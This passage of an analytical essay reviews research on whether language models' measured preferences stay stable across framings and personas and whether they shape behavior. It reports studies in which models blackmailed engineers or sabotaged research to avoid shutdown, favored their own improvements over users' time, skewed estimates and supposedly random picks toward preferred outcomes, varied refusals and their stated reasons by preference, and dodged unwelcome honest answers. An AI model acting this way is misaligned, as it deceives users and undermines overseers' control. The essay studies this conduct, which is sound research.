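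The test assumes that every item is equally noisy, but the Thurstonian formula in *Utility Engineering* does not. Suppose A is always worth 1 and B always worth 0.5, while C varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A then beats B every time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 69% of the time. These percentages break the rule, although the formula describes them perfectly with a single ranking. Neither kind of model can describe a true circle, such as the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman. The better evidence for mixtures is their success in predicting unseen pairs, which was greatest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

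Chawla and Thompson counted the orderings with a measure that equals 1 when a single ordering carries all the weight. On the moral dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The second figure is close to the maximum of five orderings they allowed, and the method became less reliable at five when they tested it on artificial data. Human answers to the same dilemmas scored 2.57. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, prioritized children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, prioritized doctors and executives. But those answers came from many people, so they show disagreement within a group and can't serve as a standard for one person.

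The results on factual questions are a reason not to treat each ordering as a separate set of goals. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its orderings, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in the most common one. That is no reason to think part of the model wants Denver to be bigger. The researchers call this structured confusion, but they interpret the mixtures on moral questions as plural values. That may be right, but the statistics look the same in both cases, and the researchers have no independent check on what the orderings represent.

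Their formula also draws a new ordering for every comparison, so the fit can't show whether a conversation that starts with one ordering keeps to it. Separate agents with separate goals should each keep their own ordering. Researchers could test this by asking for many comparisons within one conversation, but they would need to hide the earlier answers from the model, which might otherwise just stay consistent with them.

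### Who is asking

In the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic reported that who asks a question can matter more than how it is worded. The model chose which of two tasks to complete, from a set of 3,600, under several versions of the question. Rankings from most versions had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. The exception was the ranking from a version that asked which task seemed most helpful, which had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ranking of tasks the model preferred. This is some evidence against the suggestion that all of a model's answers come from a single wish to please the user, at least if pleasing a user means helping.

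Anthropic also asked the model to choose between improvements to its own situation, of kinds it had suggested earlier, and small benefits to a user, such as several hours of saved work. The model chose its own improvement 59% of the time when asked neutrally, and at least 83% of the time when the question opened with a statement that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. Within a given framing, however, the model was steady, departing from its majority answer only 8% of the time over 30 changes of wording and option order.

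Who is asking may be relevant to the model's choice. A welfare team can act on the answer, and its interest gives the model a reason to take its own situation seriously. An employee might tell a union representative more about working conditions than she would tell a stranger. But when the team introduces itself, it also hints at which answer it would welcome. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the team say it hopes the model will put users first. If the model's choices follow the team's hopes, it is probably deferring to the questioner.

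Even when the welfare team asked, Claude Mythos Preview chose its own improvement over preventing a minor harm, such as an insult to a user, only 12% of the time. We can say with some confidence that it ranks avoiding harm above its own improvements. It also ranks those improvements above a few hours of a user's time, but whether well above or only slightly depends on who asks.

### What personas share

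A prompt can also give a model a different persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models as they took on different personas. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B choose between tasks as its usual helpful assistant, and then under prompts that gave it other personas, including an evil one. The evil persona's preferences were weakly negatively correlated with the assistant's (−0.15).

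The researchers then built a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to predict how much the assistant would like a task. The probe's readings also correlated with the evil persona's preferences (+0.24), which would not be expected if it had captured only the assistant's preferences. In another test, it scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones for the assistant, but harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones for the evil persona.

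Gilg and colleagues also changed the model's choices directly by adding the probe's pattern to its activity for one task and subtracting it for the other. Across six personas, the chance of choosing a given task rose from about 5% when they subtracted the pattern for that task to about 95% when they added it. In open conversation, the same intervention appeared to make the evil persona more evil.

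So these personas seem to share a way of marking a task as good by the current character's standards, but they differ in which tasks they mark that way. Sharing this mechanism does not make them one agent with one set of goals, just as two people can want opposite outcomes even though their brains process likes and dislikes in much the same way. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences common to all the personas, as we might expect if one hidden agent were behind them all, and found no clear sign of any.

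The sharing is also limited. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. In the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, the researchers compared the assistant with a sadistic character created through extra training rather than a prompt. A probe trained on either one could not predict the other's preferences.

### Three ways to read the shifts

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. On this account, the preferences in a vlog script belong to its presenter, and "Claude" is another character, though one the model plays most of the time. The account easily explains the evil persona, since an actor can play a murderer. It also lets us attribute goals, as long as we attribute them to characters. Gilg and colleagues lean toward this view when they discuss whose welfare might matter.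 They think welfare requires broadly consistent preferences, which makes personas better candidates for welfare than models.

Another reading is that one agent is responding sensibly to its task, as a journalist with firm political views can write both a balanced article and an angry column. This reading fits the modest size of most context effects and their tendency to follow the task more closely than the wording. It fits the evil persona less well. If the assistant were only pretending to like harmful tasks, we might expect the probe to keep scoring harmless ones higher. Instead, it scored harmful tasks higher, though this preference was weaker than the assistant's preference for harmless ones. Part of the assistant may have persisted under the evil persona, but the probe was also somewhat biased toward the persona that the researchers had trained it on.

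A third possibility is that the model has several sets of goals and the context selects one. The mixtures that Chawla and Thompson found are the most direct evidence for this, but Denver shows that they are far from conclusive.

The correlation of 0.96 between contexts barely helps us choose among these readings, because almost any character, agent or set of human-like goals would put nuclear war at the bottom of the list. The readings make different predictions about the close and disputed choices, where the preferences shift, and no study has yet asked a model to step outside its task and answer those again. Until someone does, it is safer to include the context in the claim and say that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks restraining AI above a single life *when it writes school essays*. An interpretationist can accept that as a real, if narrow, goal attribution, because it predicts what the model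 will choose in its next school essay. It doesn't justify a prediction about what Claude will choose as a news writer.

Some shifts may be desirable. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that a model can have good reason to violate each of them. They would let a model depart from consistency when it has a recognizable moral or contextual reason and makes that reason clear. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) takes the stricter view they oppose. It reports that GPT, Mistral and Llama models contradicted their own earlier answers to moral questions, even when applying a single school of moral thought, and treats such contradictions as grounds for doubting the models' integrity.

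Stenseke and colleagues discuss how models ought to behave, not what they want. Their standard is still useful here, because a shift that has a good reason is poor evidence against a goal. Claude's firmness about harm and flexibility about a user's time could meet that standard. Its choices in the school essay probably don't, because although a writer may have reason to *discuss* AI risk more in an essay, it is hard to think of a reason why saving a life should matter less there than in a news article. A reader who saw only the essay would also not learn that Claude chose differently elsewhere.

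### Whether training can produce one character

Developers try to give a model a single character that it keeps in every setting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid a shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with more of these examples.

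They then matched that result by training on a far smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training the model to advise other people changed its own conduct in scenarios where it acted on its own with software tools. The model also did better on a separate audit of its behavior, while training on near-copies of the test had not improved its audit results. In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

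This is some of the best evidence that a model can have a disposition that holds across very different contexts. But one of the same team's findings favors the role-play account. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a cancer research project much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and a name should not change what a single agent wants. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falling back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in fiction.

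Jack Lindsey's December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic, reporting that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing their most successful methods, on older models and a few kinds of misconduct. A developer's statement that it trained a model to have a certain value is therefore weak evidence that the model has that value in every context. Showing that it does requires testing the model in contexts far from the training.

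### People in their roles

People's conduct also depends on their roles. A defense lawyer may argue for a client she believes is guilty, and a man may buy the cheapest coffee for his office but an expensive kind for his home. We still regard the lawyer as one person with her own view of her client.

One reason is that we can ask her over dinner what she really thinks. Her roles also compete for the same time and money, so she has to decide how much her work matters compared with her family. In each role she remembers what she did in the others, and if the roles conflict badly enough, she may change jobs.

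A model answering in separate conversations lacks most of this. It has no equivalent of the lawyer's dinner, because the question asked without any framing is just another context, and in the utility experiment it was the second most unusual of the five. The contexts also don't compete for anything. The Claude that ranks a life lower in a school essay takes nothing from the Claude that writes the news, and neither has to live with the other's choices. The lawyer example shows that one agent can behave differently in different roles, but a defender who cites it still has to show that the model is one agent.

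Researchers could fill part of this gap by adapting the test Plott's account suggests. They could show a model its conflicting choices from all five contexts and ask it to settle on one, starting from a different context each time. If it keeps choosing the answer it gave in the starting context, the preference probably belongs to the role rather than the model.

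## Whether measured preferences guide what models do

A preference could hold in every context and still affect only a model's answers to questions about it. If a woman says she wants to run a marathon, we expect her to train in bad weather, pay the entry fee and start again after an injury. If she was healthy and had the time but did none of this for years, we would doubt that she wanted to run one, however consistently she said so.

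### Better essays for a better cause

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly. They used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but none of the most advanced. Each model chose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving different animals, and enacting different policies. They fitted utilities to these choices as in *Utility Engineering*. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

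The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a contest in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For example, a winning essay on bike lanes might save 60 giant pandas. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Three other models judged 8,400 such pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

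The judges rated more than half of the pairs as ties. In the rest, they preferred the entry written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. No model showed a reliable advantage for highly ranked outcomes on any task.

By itself, a result so close to 50% could mean that the tasks left no room for improvement, that the judges couldn't recognize better work, or that the models ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons:

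| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging to try harder against no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The effect of urging shows that the models could do better and that the judges noticed when they did. The harmful causes, such as research into weapons that target ethnic groups, appeared in the same place in the prompt as the ranked outcomes. These causes made the work worse even after the researchers had removed refusals, so the models can't have been ignoring what the contest would fund.

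The main comparison can't rule out that the models did their best for any good cause, because many low-ranked outcomes were good too. Such a model would write equally well to save one person or a thousand, even though saving one ranks lower. But the models also wrote no better for highly ranked outcomes than in a contest with no outcome at stake, even when a thousand lives depended on the result. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably produce larger differences in essay quality, and letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

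### Disbelief, diligence and harm

In *Do LLMs have desires*, an essay about the experiment, the researchers conclude that paired choices don't identify desires that motivate models the way human desires motivate people. They would assume that models lack desires until someone shows otherwise.

A reader of the essay objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. A model might want to save pandas and still doubt that writing an essay on bike lanes would save any. The reply was that the harmful causes had changed the models' work, and that in their written reasoning the models treated the promise as real much more often than they expressed suspicion. But a model may have learned to hold back whenever a prompt mentions weapons, whether or not it believes the prompt, so the first point isn't decisive.

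Other experiments suggest that promises in prompts often have little effect on models. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros. Offering the models money had no detectable effect on their accuracy. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that incentives affected models in bargaining and committee tasks built around those incentives, but that merely stating an incentive in a prompt was not enough. Zhou and Ackerman's results may therefore partly reflect how little models respond to promises, as well as how weak their preferences are.

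A second possibility is that models already work as well as the user seems to want. A conscientious translator does the same job for every client, including those whose favorite charity she dislikes. Urging a model to try harder shows that it can do better, but it also changes the request, because the user is now asking for exceptional work. On this reading, the model has a goal of serving the user. That gives little support for attributing the goals in the ranking to it, because a translator who believed that a better translation would save a thousand lives would surely take more care than usual.

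The harmful causes raise a different problem for the researchers' conclusion. If a model writes a worse grant abstract when winning would fund a weapon, it behaves as we would expect of something that wants to prevent the weapon. Models may avoid bad outcomes without striving for good ones. The main experiment offers a hint of this too. Among the pairs with the largest gaps in utility, the entry for the highly ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. The essay attributes this to government policies, where the models seemed to do worse work for policies they disliked and no better work for those they favored.

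However, a model trained to refuse harmful requests might also produce worse work when it stops short of refusing. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes without having the models rank them, so we don't know whether the quality of the work drops further the more a model dislikes the cause. If it does, even among causes no developer would have trained the model to refuse, that would be good evidence that a value is affecting the work.

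### Preferences in advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked at a wider range of behavior. They asked five unnamed leading models to compare every pair among 72 possible donation recipients. The resulting order had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with the order the models gave when they ranked half of the recipients directly.

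In separate conversations, a user said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two recipients should get it. The models' advice closely matched their measured preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This advice matters to users, but the correlations are less impressive than they sound because both questions call for nearly the same answer. The researchers had measured preferences by asking which recipient has "the most positive impact on the world", and a model that answers this consistently will naturally recommend the same recipient to a donor.

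The refusals are more informative, because the researchers did not ask for them in the question about preferences. Models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers repeated each question up to 100 times until they got an answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models also gave different reasons depending on the recipients, calling the donation a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least preferred quarter and in 96% to 99% of those involving the most preferred quarter. A user who read only one refusal could not tell that the model's preferences had influenced it.

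Slama and colleagues then tested whether the models would perform better for recipients they preferred. The user was in a competition and promised to donate the winnings if the model correctly answered a yes-or-no question about a short passage. Two models were more accurate when a preferred recipient stood to gain, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. This tiny difference produced a strong correlation (0.64) only because the researchers averaged over 9,427 questions for each recipient, which removed most of the noise.

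Refusals on these questions were also mixed. Of the three models that refused, one did so more often for recipients it ranked low, another for recipients it ranked high, and the third showed no clear pattern. The researchers found no effect of preferences on success in harder tasks that required web searches or hacking, but they compared only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

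The models may have had little room to improve in these experiments, a possibility that Zhou and Ackerman's results rule out more clearly. Before settling on writing tasks, Zhou and Ackerman urged models to do their best on standard science, mathematics and coding tests, but this didn't improve their performance. If a model already does all it can on a test, we can't infer its preferences from its score.

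### How far people's wishes show in what they do

People often fail to act on their stated attitudes, so a defender might repeat the parity argument here. In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of studies and found that the correlation between attitudes and behavior was rarely above 0.30. Stephen Kraus pooled 88 studies in 1995 and found an average correlation of 0.38. If half of a group favored giving blood and half gave it, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that 69% of those in favor gave blood, compared with 31% of the others.

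The 0.38 isn't directly comparable with the correlations for models, because Kraus's figure mostly describes differences between people, while Slama and colleagues compared one model's average behavior toward different recipients. Experiments that change people's intentions offer a fairer comparison. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 of them in 2006 and found that treatments that changed intentions by d = 0.66 changed behavior by d = 0.36. If two sets of essays differed in quality by d = 0.36, an essay from the better set would beat one from the other set about 60% of the time. The upper end of Zhou and Ackerman's interval is 53.6%, and leaving out ties tends to make a difference look larger than it is.

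That comparison is rough, because the human experiments mostly measured things like exercise and diet. Research on incentives is closer to the contest. In 1998, Douglas Jenkins and colleagues pooled 39 studies of financial incentives and found a correlation of 0.34 with how much work people did, but no relation with how well they did it. Only a handful of the studies had measured quality, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people would have written better essays for the pandas.

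In a large experiment published in 2018, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had online workers press two keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point each time they completed the pair:

| Payment for every 100 points | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent to the worker | 2,029 |
| 10 cents to the worker | 2,175 |
| 1 cent to the Red Cross | 1,907 |
| 10 cents to the Red Cross | 1,918 |

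Workers scored about 25% more when they earned money for the Red Cross than when they earned nothing, but their scores hardly differed between donations of one cent and ten. An experimenter who compared only the two donations might have concluded that the workers didn't care about the charity. Zhou and Ackerman's main comparison, between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, has the same weakness. Their comparison with a contest that funded nothing is more informative, because the workers' scores rose when a charity would benefit, while the models' writing did not improve.

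No one has run the same experiment on human writers. If people wrote no better with a thousand lives at stake than with nothing at stake, the experiment would be a poor test of whether anyone has goals.

### Where preferences do affect behavior

Some preferences show up in what models do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out, or at least begin, the one they chose. Models were more likely to pick the shorter of two versions when the work was dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This held even when both kinds of work required the same amount of text, and the gap was wider in more capable models. Developers are unlikely to have trained models to avoid dull work, since many customers want help with it. The models also avoided questions whose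 honest answer the user would probably not welcome.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five older models rate how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate conversations, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with how well the models did the tasks, at 0.33 to 0.41, similar to the figures for humans. But the tasks differed, and one was to count to a billion. A model that reports little motivation for a task may simply be predicting that it will do badly, as noted in the reply to a comment on Zhou and Ackerman's essay.

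Promising $1,000 made the models in that study more likely to choose a task, but it did not reliably improve their work. People's effort doesn't always match their choices either, though they will usually give something up to get what they want. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung, 2025) tested whether Claude models would do the same by charging them ten times as many coins to reach their favorite topic as their least favorite. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of choosing its favorite fell from 55% to 28%, while Claude Opus 4's fell only from 42% to 36%. Opus 4 may have been willing to pay for what it liked, or it may have placed little value on the coins.

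The best evidence that a model will persist for a preferred outcome comes from Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. They told models to send bitcoin to a recipient, gave them a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. As in the writing contest, the task stayed the same and only the beneficiary changed. Models tried more often for recipients they had said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Value Leakage* describes the experiment as exploratory, and with fewer than 20 recipients, some other difference between them, such as reputation, could explain part of the pattern.

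In another of their experiments, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's usual estimate, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6's about 58%. So at least some leading models act on a promised donation, which makes disbelief in the promise a less convincing explanation for Zhou and Ackerman's result.

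Preferences even affected choices that should have been random. Users asked models to pick between two leisure activities at random, and GPT-5.5 favored the ones it had rated higher, with a correlation of 0.82. When it could use the digits of a clock for randomness, the correlation was still 0.53, partly because it often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. A coin-flipping tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. The ratings may partly reflect what the model thought would be good for the user, but they predicted choices the user had told it not to base on preference.

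Changing an estimate or reinterpreting a clock takes little work and directly produces the preferred result, whereas writing a better essay takes more care and only improves the odds of winning. Models may therefore steer toward outcomes they prefer when doing so is easy, but not work harder for them. However, the two sets of experiments also used different models and different outcomes, so testing this explanation would require letting the same model pursue the same outcome in both ways.

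### Why inaction counts for more than inconsistency

The evidence that measured preferences guide behavior is weakest for the rankings of lives by country and religion. Zhou and Ackerman gave seven models a chance to act on these rankings and found no sign that they did. Preferences about donations predict advice and refusals but have little effect on performance. The evidence is stronger for an aversion to dull tasks and a general preference for good causes over bad ones, at least in some leading models.

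If a supposed goal predicts nothing a model does outside the questionnaire, that is a stronger reason to dismiss it than sensitivity to framing is. The gamblers in Las Vegas priced their bets inconsistently, but it still made sense to say they wanted to win money, because that explained the rest of what they did.

The parity argument helps little here. It would need an example of a person who really wants an outcome, believes she can bring it about, has no stronger reason to do otherwise, and still never tries to. Such a person is hard even to imagine, although many people's choices shift with the wording. When people fail to act on a wish, we usually look for a doubt, an obstacle or a competing wish, and if we find none, we conclude that they didn't want it very much.

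A critic has to rule out the same explanations for a model. Zhou and Ackerman showed that their models could write better and that they noticed what the contest would fund. They have some evidence that the models believed the promise, but they haven't ruled out that a wish to serve the user determined how hard the models tried. Their result is therefore strong evidence that those seven models lack a humanlike desire to save the highest-ranked lives, and weaker evidence about more advanced models.

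The rankings may still be harmful, although the researchers' essay suggests that misaligned preferences of this kind are probably not a safety concern. The models that Slama and colleagues tested rarely worked harder for the recipients they preferred, but they consistently told users to give those recipients money.
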